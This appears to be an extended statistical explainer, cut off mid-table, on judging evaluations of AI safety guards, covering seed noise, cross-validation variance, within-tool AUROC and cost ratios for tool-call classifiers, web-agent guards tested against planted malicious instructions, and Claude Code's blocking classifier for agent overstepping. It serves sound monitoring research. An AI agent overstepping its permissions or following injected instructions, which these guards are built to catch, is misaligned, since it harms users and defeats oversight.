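Zheng and colleagues also compared GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, with their own variant, Balance-GRPO. Balance-GRPO gives more weight to whichever class, safe or unsafe, the model is currently less accurate on. They tested both on 100 recorded agent runs, or traces, that people had checked by hand.

| Training method | Correct on 50 safe traces | Correct on 50 unsafe traces | Accuracy |
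|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34 | 41 | 75% |
| Balance-GRPO | 38 | 44 | 82% |

The classes are the same size, so accuracy equals balanced accuracy here. If the two versions had faced different traces, the standard error of the difference would be

√( 0.75 × 0.25 / 100 + 0.82 × 0.18 / 100 ) = 0.058

The interval for the 7-point gain is therefore plus or minus 11 points, from −4 to +18.

A paired comparison could be more precise, but the paper does not give the number of discordant traces. From the accuracy for each class, a reader can work out only that Balance-GRPO corrected seven more errors than it introduced. McNemar's exact test then gives different verdicts depending on the missing count:

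| Errors corrected | Errors introduced | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.065 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.14 |

The gain is significant at the 5% level only if Balance-GRPO introduced at most one new error. The gain within either class alone would not be significant. Even with no new errors, correcting three errors on the unsafe traces gives a p-value of 0.25, and correcting four on the safe traces gives 0.125.

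A hundred traces are enough to establish a large difference. TS-Guard was right on 56 of them, 26 points behind StepGuard, and the unpaired interval on that gap is plus or minus 12 points.

On the paper's larger benchmarks, Balance-GRPO raises balanced accuracy from 81.8% to 82.4%. This 0.6-point gain may well be training noise, since the two early versions of StepGuard differed by 1.7 points in average accuracy. Balance-GRPO has a larger effect on what it was designed to reduce, the gap between accuracy on safe and unsafe examples, which falls from 13.0 to 8.0 points.

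### Five retrained classifiers on the same 500 calls

Suppose the team with the tool-call classifier retrains it four more times, each time with a new seed, and scores all five versions on the same 500 calls. Their leads over the lookup table are +0.375, −0.875, +1.25, −0.25 and +0.625 points of balanced accuracy. The average lead is 0.225 points and the standard deviation is 0.82, so

standard error of the average = 0.82 / √5 = 0.37 points

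With only five values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96. The interval is 0.225 plus or minus 1.01, or about −0.8 to +1.2.

This is only a quarter as wide as the interval of −3.9 to +4.6 that the team calculated for its first classifier, but it answers a narrower question. It estimates how far classifiers trained in this way would lead the table, on average, on these particular 500 calls. If the calls happen to suit the classifier, all five leads are too high by a similar amount, and averaging them does not help. For new calls, the variance has two parts:

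variance of the average lead = test-set variance + training variance / number of seeds

The test-set variance is the square of the paired standard error from the first classifier, 2.17² = 4.70. The training variance is 0.82² = 0.67, and it is the only part that shrinks as the team adds seeds.

| Seeds | Test calls | Test-set part | Training part | 95% interval around the average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
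| 1 | 500 | 4.70 | 0.67 | ± 4.5 points |
| 5 | 500 | 4.70 | 0.13 | ± 4.3 points |
| 100 | 500 | 4.70 | 0.01 | ± 4.3 points |
| 5 | 2,000 | 1.18 | 0.13 | ± 2.2 points |

With five seeds, the interval for a general claim runs from about −4.1 to +4.5, not from −0.8 to +1.2. Another 95 seeds would hardly narrow it, but four times as many calls would nearly halve its width. The formula slightly overstates the noise because the five versions make some of their errors on different calls, and that part of the noise averages out. Correcting for this would narrow the five-seed interval, but to no narrower than plus or minus 4.0.

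The team can leave out the training part if it will deploy its first classifier and never retrain it, because it then only needs to know how that classifier does on new calls. To claim that this way of training beats a lookup table, it has to include both parts.

Training noise is sometimes larger than the sampling noise from the test set. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, the researchers fine-tuned the safety classifier Llama-Guard-3 five times on the same 480 examples, changing only the seed. On a fixed test set with 573 unsafe items, sensitivity ranged from 80.3% to 85.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, compared with a test-set standard error of about 1.6 points. Four of the five versions exceeded the study's limit on false alarms, so a team that trained only once could have reported either a pass or a failure.

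### Reporting the best seed

If the team reports only its third version, the lead becomes 1.25 points. The lookup table scores 81.5% every time the team builds it from the same data, so that report would compare the best of five attempts with a single one.

The best of five normally distributed results is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.95 points when the standard deviation is 0.82. So if classifiers trained this way had no average lead on these calls, the best of five would still appear to lead by almost a point, and the best of 20 by about 1.5. If each version were equally likely to score above or below the table, at least one of the five would score above it 97% of the time.

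The team can avoid this by reporting the average over all its seeds. If it plans to deploy a single version, it can instead choose the best one on separate validation data and report that version's score on the test set. Zheng and colleagues selected their main checkpoints on validation data. If the team tries several settings for the classifier, it should also try several amounts of shrinkage or several ways of grouping the tools for the table, and choose among them on the same validation data.

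Selection can also favour the competitor. Some guards, including TS-Guard, can give a verdict between safe and unsafe. Zheng and colleagues scored these guards with that verdict counted as safe and with it counted as unsafe, then reported the better result. If anything, this understates StepGuard's lead over TS-Guard.

### Why overlapping splits are not independent

Redrawing the training and test sets captures some of both kinds of noise, but the results vary less than they would with fresh data because every split comes from the same pool of examples. If each test set holds a random 20% of the data, any two test sets share about a fifth of their examples, and the two training sets share about four-fifths. Unusual examples in the pool therefore affect many of the results in the same way.

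Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a correction that is now widely used. Suppose a single split gives a result with variance σ², and the results of any two splits have a correlation of ρ. As *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) sets out their derivation, the average over J splits has the variance

σ² × ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/J )

More splits shrink the second term but not the first. The observed variance between splits, S², does not reveal σ² directly, because correlated results lie closer together. It estimates σ² × (1 − ρ). Nadeau and Bengio approximate ρ by the share of the data in the test set, n_test / (n_test + n_train). Substituting both gives

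corrected variance of the average = S² × ( 1/J + n_test / n_train )

An ordinary t-test uses only S²/J.

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) works through a comparison of two algorithms on 50 splits, each with nine times as many training examples as test examples. The difference averages 2.5 points, with a standard deviation of 4.0 across splits.

| Test | Standard error | t | p-value |
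|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paired t-test | 4.0 × √(1/50) = 0.57 points | 4.42 | 0.000055 |
| Corrected t-test | 4.0 × √(1/50 + 1/9) = 1.45 points | 1.73 | 0.091 |

The researchers could not make this difference significant by drawing more splits, either. With an unlimited number, the corrected standard error would fall only to 4.0 × √(1/9) = 1.33 points, and the p-value would stay at about 0.06. The ordinary standard error keeps shrinking toward zero as splits are added, so enough computing time can make almost any difference significant. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026) reports ordinary p-values between 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻⁵⁶ next to the corrected ones, and warns that the overlap between training sets makes the ordinary ones unreliable.

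Redrawing the splits can also measure very little of the total noise. For one case of five-fold cross-validation with 250 examples, *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) gives a total variance of 1.04 × 10⁻⁴, of which only 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ (about 2.5%) came from how the examples were assigned to folds.

The correction is an approximation. Bengio and Grandvalet (2003), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for all kinds of data. In the setting of *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026), where a test has many input variables and at least three folds, the correction overstates the variance. The ordinary test understates it whenever the folds' results are positively correlated. For a safety claim, an interval that is somewhat too wide is usually better than one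 that is too narrow.

### Ten seeds that were also ten splits

The word "seed" can mean a new split of the data. The main experiments in *Regime-Conditional Verification* use ten seeds, each with its own split into 45% for training, 35% for calibration and 20% for testing. All responses to a prompt stay in the same part of the split. The researchers trained probes on each of the six combinations of classifier and dataset, then reversed the classifier verdicts that the probes classified as wrong.

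A language model, GPT-5-Nano, supplied the labels for this training. To check that the corrections did not merely copy its judgments, the researchers scored them again with human labels that the probes had never seen, and tested whether the probes still caught the same share of the unsafe items that each classifier had missed. Two of the results on the WildGuardMix dataset follow.

| Classifier | Share caught, model's labels | Share caught, human labels | Average group size per seed | p-value |
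|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3 | 34.6% | 37.4% | 70 | 0.10 |
| WildGuard | 29.1% | 29.1% | 24 | 0.99 |

The study does not describe either change as distinguishable from seed noise. The groups are small because these classifiers miss few unsafe items on this dataset. In a group of 24, one item changes the share by more than 4 points, and the standard error within one seed is about 9 points, so even a p-value of 0.99 does not show that the two sets of labels give the same answer.

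These p-values compare two answer keys for the same corrected verdicts, so they don't test whether the corrections work. The evidence that the corrections work is much stronger. By the model's labels, accuracy rose on every seed for all six combinations, in one case from 78.7% to 92.0% with standard deviations below half a point. By the human labels, accuracy rose for four combinations but fell for the other two, both on WildGuardMix, from 95.0% to 94.6% for Llama-Guard-3 and from 98.7% to 95.7% for WildGuard. However, WildGuard's developers had trained it on much of this dataset, which may have inflated its original score.

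The researchers used ordinary paired t-tests across the ten seeds. If training and calibration data count together, the ratio of test to training data is 20/80, and Nadeau and Bengio's adjustment multiplies the variance by (0.1 + 0.25)/0.1 = 3.5. The p-value of 0.10 would rise to about 0.35, so that result would still not be significant. The researchers also report that, in five of the combinations, correction brings the classifiers' agreement with the human labels closer to GPT-5-Nano's own, with p-values of up to 0.042. The largest of these would rise to about 0.24 and no longer be significant. The 13-point gain would remain significant under any plausible adjustment of the variance.

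### A tie on accuracy between two fall predictors

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a safety critic for a four-legged robot. The critic is a group of neural networks that uses the robot's state and next action to predict whether the robot is about to fall. They compared it with SafeFall, an earlier predictor from humanoid robot research, in simulations where random disturbances hit the robot.

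| Measure | Critic, flat ground | SafeFall, flat ground | Critic, uneven ground | SafeFall, uneven ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.616 ± 0.020 | 0.620 ± 0.027 | 0.580 ± 0.025 | 0.548 ± 0.023 |
| Share of falls missed | 0.080 ± 0.009 | 0.168 ± 0.017 | 0.176 ± 0.020 | 0.248 ± 0.011 |
| Share of safe episodes with a false alarm | 0.074 ± 0.005 | 0.016 ± 0.002 | 0.061 ± 0.007 | 0.013 ± 0.001 |
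| Steps of warning before a fall | 30.0 ± 1.3 | 12.1 ± 0.5 | 24.8 ± 1.8 | 16.8 ± 0.6 |

The paper does not define the ± in these results or give the number of runs behind them. It states only that the values combine all seeds, episodes and disturbance rates. Its graphs of the robot's performance show standard errors, some explicitly over five seeds. If the ± is also a standard error, the 0.4-point difference in accuracy on flat ground has an interval of about ±6.5 points. If it is a standard deviation over five seeds, the interval is about ±3 points. In either case, the results don't show whether one predictor is more accurate or the two are equally accurate.

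The critic clearly warns earlier than SafeFall on either reading of the ±. On flat ground the difference is 18 steps, with an interval of about 15 to 21 even if the ± is a standard error. The simulation runs at 50 steps per second, so the critic warns 0.6 seconds before a fall and SafeFall warns 0.24 seconds before.

Accuracy does not reflect this difference because Ju and colleagues calculated it only from the last five steps of each episode. They did this to be fair to SafeFall, which is trained to treat only the last tenth of a second before a fall as unsafe. A predictor that raises the alarm 30 steps before a fall and one that raises it 12 steps before both count as correct in the last five steps. Yet the earlier warning gives a controller trying to keep the robot upright more than twice as long to act. The shorter warning may be enough for SafeFall's original purpose, which is to switch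 to a movement that softens the fall.

Opposite errors can also cancel out in an accuracy score. On flat ground, the critic misses about half as many falls as SafeFall but raises more than four times as many false alarms.

The accuracy figures are doubtful. If the critic misses 8.0% of falls and raises false alarms in 7.4% of safe episodes, its accuracy should be about 92% for any mix of falls and safe episodes, but the reported figure is 61.6%. If both error rates were shares of all episodes, accuracy would be 84.6%. One of the measures must therefore differ from its stated definition, so the tie on accuracy is weak evidence.

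Warning time also needs caution, because a predictor that always expected a fall would give the longest warning. The critic's average warning of 30 steps is longer than the 25-step horizon that Ju and colleagues found worked best for training it. Some of the earliest alarms may be real predictions, and others may come from a general tendency to raise alarms. The researchers could separate the two by setting both predictors to the same rate of false alarms over whole episodes and comparing their warning times. SafeFall would also warn earlier with a more sensitive threshold, though perhaps not by much, because its safety scores tend to drop sharply just before the robot falls.

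## Two reported gains whose intervals exclude zero

Learned models sometimes clearly beat a simple rule. Two studies from 2026 report gains whose 95% intervals exclude zero: a large gain based on a few dozen informative test cases, and a gain of only 1.49 percentage points based on almost 18,000 examples.

### Ranking plans that start from the same image

In *Risk-Triggered Search*, Deng, Lan and colleagues (2026) study simulated robots that plan several steps ahead from a camera image. A robot can reach its goal and still do something hazardous on the way, such as crossing a forbidden zone. The researchers therefore trained a small classifier, called a risk head, to predict whether a proposed plan will break a safety rule. If the risk head flags a plan, the controller searches for a safer one close to it.

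They tested what information the risk head needs on two tasks, TwoRoom (moving between two rooms) and Reacher (moving a jointed arm). Each task had 128 test states, with 17 candidate plans per state that all start from the same image. The head has to rank the hazardous plans above the safe ones. The AUROC in the following table compares each hazardous plan only with safe plans from the same state.

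| Input to the risk head | TwoRoom | Reacher |
|---|---|---|
| State only | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| State and planned actions | 0.547 [0.476, 0.622] | 0.527 [0.421, 0.630] |
| Predicted future | 0.791 [0.733, 0.844] | 0.791 [0.700, 0.874] |
| Paired gain of the third over the second | +0.243 [0.145, 0.337] | +0.263 [0.119, 0.405] |

The first row follows from the definition of AUROC. A head whose only input is the state gives all 17 plans the same score, so every pairing of a hazardous plan with a safe one is a tie and counts as half. The AUROC is therefore exactly 0.5, even if the head distinguishes dangerous places from safe ones very well.

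The second head also received the planned actions, but both of its intervals include 0.5. The third used a world model, a pretrained network that predicts how the scene will develop if the robot carries out the plan. All the heads had 327,425 parameters, so a larger head cannot explain the gain. They also had the same training procedure and labels, and Deng and colleagues used three training seeds.

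But the third head used predictions from a large pretrained world model. The world model calculates these from the state, the planned actions and the robot's recent actions, so it adds little information that the second head did not have in some form. It does add a calculation of the actions' consequences, which a small head trained on 128 states apparently could not learn. A bigger head trained on far more data might do better from the actions alone.

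### How many states count

A state can contribute to this AUROC only if it has at least one hazardous and one safe plan. Deng and colleagues report 56 such states for TwoRoom and 19 for Reacher in a test of a later version of the heads, which used the same number of states and plans. If both tests used the same states, only 19 states contributed to the Reacher AUROC, although the test included 2,176 plans.

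The intervals are wide enough to reflect this. The reported interval around 0.527 on Reacher is ±0.10, but it would be about ±0.03 if all the plans were independent. Even so, the gains are about 5.0 standard errors from zero on TwoRoom and 3.6 on Reacher. Three seeds are too few to measure training noise well, but that noise would have to be very large to cancel a gain of 0.24.

Pairing did not make these intervals narrower. Putting the reported intervals into Miller's formula for the paired standard error gives a correlation of about −0.1 between the two heads' scores on each task. One head was close to guessing, so its score on a state was nearly unrelated to the other's.

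A high AUROC within each state also does not determine which threshold to use. On PushT, a task in which the robot pushes a block, one head reached a within-state AUROC of 0.985. With a high threshold, it rejected none of the 242 safe plans the robot had originally proposed, but it caught only 3.5% of the hazardous candidates. Lowering the threshold raised the share of hazardous candidates caught to 96.5%, but the head then rejected 17 of the safe plans.

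Deng and colleagues did not include a category lookup among their baselines. A lookup by state would score 0.5 by construction. A lookup by type of plan might score higher, but the second head barely beat chance even though it saw the actions and could have learned such a rule. That suggests there was little to gain from the type of plan, although a small head may have missed a pattern.

They did compare learned models with an average in another experiment, and the average had lower error. At 118 points where the risk head had raised an alarm, they tried to predict whether another round of search would be worthwhile. The learned models had mean squared errors of 0.2086 on a maze task and 0.1819 on Reacher, while predicting the same average every time gave 0.2052 and 0.1722.

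### Four calls to delete a file

The same measure can test a tool-call classifier against a lookup table of per-action means. The table gives every call to one tool the same score, so its within-tool AUROC is exactly 0.5. A classifier that reliably scores above 0.5 is using information that the table lacks, as with balanced accuracy within a tool. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) makes the same point about predicting whether a language model will solve a problem, where any predictor that uses only the question scores exactly 0.5 among attempts at the same question.

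Suppose a test set contains these four calls to "delete file":

| File to be deleted | Label | Table's score | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared database backup | Unsafe | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Another user's notes | Unsafe | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Old log the user named | Safe | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Temporary build file | Safe | 0.67 | 0.20 |

There are four pairs of one unsafe and one safe call. The table ties on all four, and each tie counts as half, so its AUROC is 2/4 = 0.5. The classifier ranks three pairs correctly but scores the old log above the other user's notes, so its AUROC is 3/4 = 0.75.

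Four calls are far too few to show that this result is reliable. If the classifier's scores were random, the two unsafe calls would be equally likely to take any two of the four places in the ranking. Two of the six possible arrangements give an AUROC of 0.75 or more, so random scores would do this well a third of the time. They would rank the calls perfectly one time in six.

The way the team calculates the table's rates can also distort the comparison. If it scores each of these calls with the unsafe rate of the other three, each unsafe call gets 1/3 and each safe call gets 2/3. The table then ranks every safe call above every unsafe one, so its AUROC is 0. A classifier with no skill has an AUROC of 0.5 and would seem to beat the table by that much. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* describes this effect and keeps 0.5 as the neutral reference. Ordinary cross-validation can cause a milder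 version of the same error, because each part of the data gets slightly different rates.

With more calls, the test becomes useful. For a tool with U unsafe and S safe calls, the standard error of the AUROC of a classifier with no skill is

√( (U + S + 1) / (12 × U × S) )

The team's 500 calls include 40 unsafe and 20 safe deletions, so the standard error of the AUROC on deletions is 0.08, and the classifier would need an AUROC above about 0.66 to be significantly better than chance. If the team pools the same-tool pairs from all six tools, the standard error falls to 0.044. The test then has about 80% power to detect a within-tool AUROC of 0.62, assuming that the calls are independent. 500 calls are far too few to confirm a 0.375-point lead in balanced accuracy, but they are enough to test whether the classifier's scores contain a moderate amount of information beyond the tool's name.

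### Overall AUROC and AUROC within a tool

An overall AUROC can hide this knowledge almost completely. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* splits it into two parts:

overall AUROC = λ × AUROC within categories + (1 − λ) × AUROC between categories

Here λ is the share of unsafe–safe pairs in which both examples come from the same category. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) gives a similar formula for two groups of patients. In the six-tool example, λ is about 0.10. The lookup table scores 0.5 within tools and 0.887 between them, which gives the overall 0.85. If a classifier kept the table's order of tools and ranked the calls to each tool perfectly, its overall score would be only 0.90. Raising the within-tool score to 0.79, the level the risk heads reached on TwoRoom and Reacher when given predicted futures, would add 0.03 to the overall score.

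A predictor can also score well overall without any skill within categories. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), a predictor called EarlyEval reached an overall AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything, but its AUROC among runs of the same task was exactly 0.500, which is chance level. After one turn, a baseline with three length features beat the best probe on the model's hidden states by 0.071 overall, but it was also at chance within tasks. On another dataset in the same study, within-task AUROC reached up to 0.653, so prediction within a task is sometimes possible.

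Which of the two scores matters depends on the decision. Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, argue that the score within a hospital is the most relevant one if doctors use a model to decide whom to treat there. The same applies to a robot choosing between plans from one state. A guard that applies a single threshold to every tool also needs to rank calls to different tools correctly. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) recommends the overall AUROC for scores used across tasks in this way, because an average of within-task scores leaves out comparisons between tasks. A team can therefore use the within-tool score to check whether its classifier has learned something new, but the overall score better reflects how the guard will use it. If only the within-tool score is good,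 the guard may still benefit from the classifier by using a separate threshold for each tool.

### A 1.49-point lead on nine benchmarks

JudiAct is a guard for assistants that handle images as well as text. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Guarding with Judgment*, trained it to choose whether to allow a request, add a warning, ask for clarification or refuse. On nine public benchmarks, they placed JudiAct and seven other guards in front of the same answer model and scored the answers users would receive.

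JudiAct averaged 78.89%, and the strongest competitor, GuardReasoner-VL-Eco-3B, averaged 77.41%. The difference before rounding is 1.49 points, with an interval from 0.66 to 2.38 and a p-value of 0.0008 after correction for the study's four comparisons of this kind.

The nine benchmarks contain 17,942 examples, but many are variants of one another. He and colleagues grouped the variants by source and computed the interval with a paired cluster bootstrap, using 10,000 draws within each benchmark.

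The p-value comes from a permutation test. If the two guards were equally good, it wouldn't matter which results were labeled with which guard's name. So the test repeatedly swaps the names at random, source by source, and recalculates the lead each time. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which the lead, in either direction, is at least as large as the observed one.

A formula could replace the bootstrap. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) restates Miller's correction for clustered questions. Applied to the difference dᵢ between two guards on example i, it is

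clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × sum of (dᵢ − d̄)(dⱼ − d̄)

where d̄ is the average difference, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different examples from the same source. If variants of one situation tend to favour the same guard, most of these products are positive and the interval widens.

### Why this test can resolve a small gap

The interval implies a standard error of 0.44 points, compared with 2.17 points in the worked example with 500 tool calls. The standard error is smaller mainly because He and colleagues used more examples. If they had used only 500 in the same proportions, it would have been about 2.6 points and the interval would have run from about −3.7 to +6.6, so the same lead would have been inconclusive.

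The test gives every benchmark equal weight, which makes it less precise than 17,942 examples could make it. SIUO, with 167 examples, counts as much as MM-SafetyBench, with 6,720. If the guards disagreed equally often on every benchmark and all examples were independent, the test would be about as precise as one with 5,250 equally weighted examples, and SIUO alone would contribute 39% of the variance.

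Even this test is much too small to reliably detect the lead in the worked example. Detecting a true lead of 0.375 points with 80% power would take about 190,000 examples of this kind. The smallest lead this test could detect with that power is about 1.2 points.

A second result from the study is borderline. When the guards checked finished answers instead of requests, JudiAct led its strongest competitor, GuardReasoner-Omni-7B, by 0.81 points. The bootstrap interval, from 0.14 to 1.60, excludes zero, but the permutation test gives a corrected p-value of 0.0533, just above 0.05. The correction does not explain the disagreement, because this is the largest of the four p-values and the method He and colleagues used leaves the largest unchanged.

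### One training run and nine chosen benchmarks

He and colleagues trained JudiAct once, with seed 42. They state that their intervals measure variation from sampling test examples, not variation between training seeds. A standard deviation of about 0.6 points between retrained versions would be enough to make the interval include zero if the claim were about the training method and not just this one model.

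The interval also treats the nine benchmarks as fixed, and the lead varies greatly between them.

| Benchmark | Examples | JudiAct | GuardReasoner-VL-Eco-3B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 6,720 | 74.70 | 65.33 | +9.37 |
| MSSBench | 1,960 | 64.68 | 58.31 | +6.37 |
| SIUO | 167 | 43.71 | 40.72 | +2.99 |
| MM-SafetyBench++ | 2,844 | 82.33 | 80.14 | +2.19 |
| HarmBench | 320 | 100.00 | 99.69 | +0.31 |
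| MSTS | 2,800 | 98.79 | 98.96 | −0.17 |
| VLSBench | 2,241 | 67.25 | 68.50 | −1.25 |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | 90.23 | 92.95 | −2.72 |
| XSTest | 450 | 88.35 | 92.65 | −4.30 |

These differences average 1.42 points rather than 1.49 because the statistical comparison used a different random sample of answers for SIUO. JudiAct is behind on four of the nine benchmarks. Removing MM-SafetyBench would cut its average lead to 0.4 points, and removing MSSBench as well would put it 0.4 points behind. If the nine were a random sample of possible benchmarks, the interval for the average lead would run from about −1.9 to +4.8. XSTest checks that a guard doesn't refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, and a team whose traffic resembles it has reason to prefer the competitor.

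The lead may not come from better detection of unsafe content. On three other public datasets with only "safe" and "unsafe" labels, JudiAct's average F1 score was 74.6% and the competitor's was 75.5%. In the nine-benchmark test, the competitor could only allow or refuse, while JudiAct could also have the answer model respond with a warning. A language model judged most of the answers, and it agreed with human reviewers 80% to 92% of the time in a check of 150 answers. Errors that affect both guards equally cancel in a paired comparison, but the result would favour JudiAct if the judge scored answers with warnings too highly.

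### What a category lookup would have scored

He et al. did not test a category lookup either. Their simplest baseline was the answer model without a guard, which amounts to allowing everything. JudiAct beats it by 6.70 points, with an interval from 5.76 to 7.71.

A lookup by the name of the benchmark would probably have beaten both. Five of the nine benchmarks (VLSBench, MM-SafetyBench, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and MSTS) measure only whether the answer avoids harm, so a guard that refused everything should score close to 100% on them. On the other four, the unguarded model averages 67.15%. A rule that refused everything on the first five and allowed everything on the rest would average

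(5 × 100 + 4 × 67.15) / 9 = 85.4%

which is 6.5 points more than JudiAct. Nobody could deploy this rule, because real requests do not arrive with the name of a benchmark. But it means that a high average on these nine benchmarks is weak evidence that a guard can tell safe requests from unsafe ones of the same kind.

The physical-task part of MSSBench, which has 380 safe and 380 unsafe cases, provides better evidence. Refusing every case would give a balanced accuracy of 50%, and allowing every case gives 51.6%. The competitor reaches 54.0% and JudiAct 66.2%, so JudiAct has learned to distinguish cases that can't be separated by category alone.

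A rule that always chooses "allow" also came close to JudiAct in one test on JudiBench, a benchmark that He and colleagues built. They took 170 pairs of related cases and counted a pair as correct only if the guard chose the right action for both. The constant rule got 81 pairs right and JudiAct got 83. In the other 89 pairs, where at least one case called for a different action, the constant rule got none right and JudiAct got 31. JudiBench also records a category for each request and includes 10,281 labelled training requests, so a per-category baseline would be easy to add.

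## When better prediction does not make an agent safer

Even if the team tests its classifier on enough calls to show that its lead over the lookup table is real, an agent guarded by the classifier may still do at least as much harm as one guarded by the table. Whether it does depends on how rare unsafe calls are in real use, how serious each kind of error is, and what the agent does when a guard stops or warns it.

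### When one call in a thousand is unsafe

A fifth of the calls in the constructed test set were unsafe. If only 100 of 100,000 calls were unsafe and both predictors kept their sensitivity and specificity, the table would catch 78 unsafe calls and raise 14,985 false alarms, while the classifier would catch 79 and raise 15,235. The classifier's balanced accuracy would still be 0.375 points higher, because neither rate has changed, but it would raise 250 more false alarms to catch one more unsafe call. With either predictor, fewer than one alarm in 190 would be correct.

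A simple formula compares the two:

total cost = missed unsafe calls × cost of a miss + false alarms × cost of a false alarm

The classifier is cheaper only if a miss costs more than 250 times as much as a false alarm. In general, when one predictor has both the higher sensitivity and the higher false-positive rate (the share of safe calls it flags), the preference flips at

break-even cost ratio = (1 − base rate) / base rate × extra false-positive rate / extra sensitivity

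Here that is 999 × 0.0025 / 0.01 ≈ 250. On the original test set it was 4 × 0.25 = 1, so the two predictors tied on plain accuracy.

An operator can also flag fewer tools or use no guard. The last three columns give the total penalty for three penalty ratios, with one false alarm as the unit.

| Rule | Unsafe calls caught | False alarms | Cost if a miss equals 100 false alarms | 200 false alarms | 1,000 false alarms |
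|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Table, flagging deletions only | 40 | 4,995 | 10,995 | 16,995 | 64,995 |
| Table, flagging three tools | 78 | 14,985 | 17,185 | 19,385 | 36,985 |
| Classifier | 79 | 15,235 | 17,335 | 19,435 | 36,235 |

Loss is lowest with no guard at a ratio of 100, with flagging only deletions at 200, and with the classifier at 1,000, where its advantage is about 2%. A different threshold might suit the classifier better at the lower ratios, so a fair comparison requires setting both thresholds for the operator's own ratio.

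Balanced accuracy treats one missed unsafe call as equal to 4 false alarms on the test set and 999 in this traffic, because its built-in cost ratio is the number of safe calls per unsafe one. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, objected to Youden's J because its hidden ratio also changes with the base rate, and doubted that the ratio reflects what decision makers want. For people who cannot agree on costs, *Design of Early Validation Trials of Biomarkers* suggests working out the ratio that the proposed sensitivity and specificity imply and checking whether it is absurd.

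The harm from a false alarm can also vary. In Claude Code, a blocked agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user, but according to Anthropic, the system returns to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A guard that wrongly flags 15% of safe calls would reach twenty blocks after about 133 safe calls, while one that wrongly flags 0.4% would take about 5,000.

The 0.4% is the false-alarm rate of Anthropic's full classifier pipeline on ordinary traffic. gu-log (2026), an online summary of the company's tests, also gives results for the first stage alone. That stage wrongly flags 8.5% of ordinary calls but misses 6.6% of the 52 cases of overstepping, compared with 17% for the full pipeline. Its balanced accuracy is higher, 92.5% against 91.3%, yet Anthropic deployed the full pipeline. If one call in a thousand is unsafe, using the first stage alone would make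 sense only if a miss were about 780 times as bad as a false alarm, though 52 cases are too few to estimate that ratio precisely. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data, the full pipeline had the higher balanced accuracy by about two points.

### A 1.2-point lead on an unknown number of steps

Some newer guards try to predict the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) use a language model to forecast what an action will do to the screen and to the rest of the task, then check the forecast against written safety policies. They tested the guard, also called SafePred, on recorded steps from WASP, a benchmark of 84 web tasks with planted malicious instructions. Each guard had to label every step as safe or unsafe.

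| Guard | Accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GuardAgent | 78.9% | 6.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.4% | 2.5% |
| HarmonyGuard | 89.5% | 5.2% |
| SafePred | 90.6% | 4.5% |

SafePred leads gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weight safety classifier from OpenAI, by 1.2 points. The paper does not state how many steps the guards labelled, so readers cannot compute a confidence interval for this lead. If the steps were independent, an unpaired test would need about 4,800 of them for the lead to be statistically significant. About 1,200 could be enough for a paired test if a fifth of the steps were unsafe and the guards disagreed as rarely as the published rates allow. At ten steps per task, 84 tasks would supply only 840 steps, and steps from the same task are usually related. The lead is too uncertain to show that SafePred labels steps more accurately.

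It also doesn't show which guard an operator should deploy. SafePred raises almost twice as many false alarms as GuardAgent, so if its accuracy is higher, it must catch more unsafe steps. Chen and colleagues report neither the sensitivity nor the share of unsafe steps, but their other figures limit what these can be. GuardAgent was wrong on 21.1% of all steps but flagged only 6.2% of the safe ones, so at least 16% of the steps must have been unsafe.

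If 20% of the steps were unsafe, SafePred's sensitivity was about 71% and the OpenAI model's was 57%. Among 100,000 calls with 100 unsafe ones, SafePred would then catch 14 more unsafe calls and raise 2,000 more false alarms, so it would break even if missing an unsafe call were about 143 times as bad as a false alarm. The same published accuracies also fit a share of 50%, in which case the gap in sensitivity would be only 4.4 points and the break-even ratio about 450.

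### A critic that made agents fail more often

The arithmetic so far depends on the assumptions that catching a harmful call prevents the harm and that a false alarm only wastes time. Both assumptions can fail when the guard interrupts an agent in the middle of a task.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small language model as a critic that predicts from an agent's steps whether the task will fail. Failure means a wrong or missing answer, not a safety violation, but acting on a prediction poses the same problem. On held-out tasks, the critic had an AUROC of 0.936. When the predicted probability of failure was above 60%, the system intervened, up to three times per task. One intervention method, rollback, undid the agent's last action and let it try again, while the other kept the action and added a warning.

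The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed on HotPotQA, a question-answering benchmark, averaged over three runs of 100 questions. These results use the critic's original probabilities. Vasudev and colleagues also tried recalibrated ones, but MiniMax still did poorly.

| Agent | Critic's AUROC for this agent | No critic | Rollback | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.982 | 57.0% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
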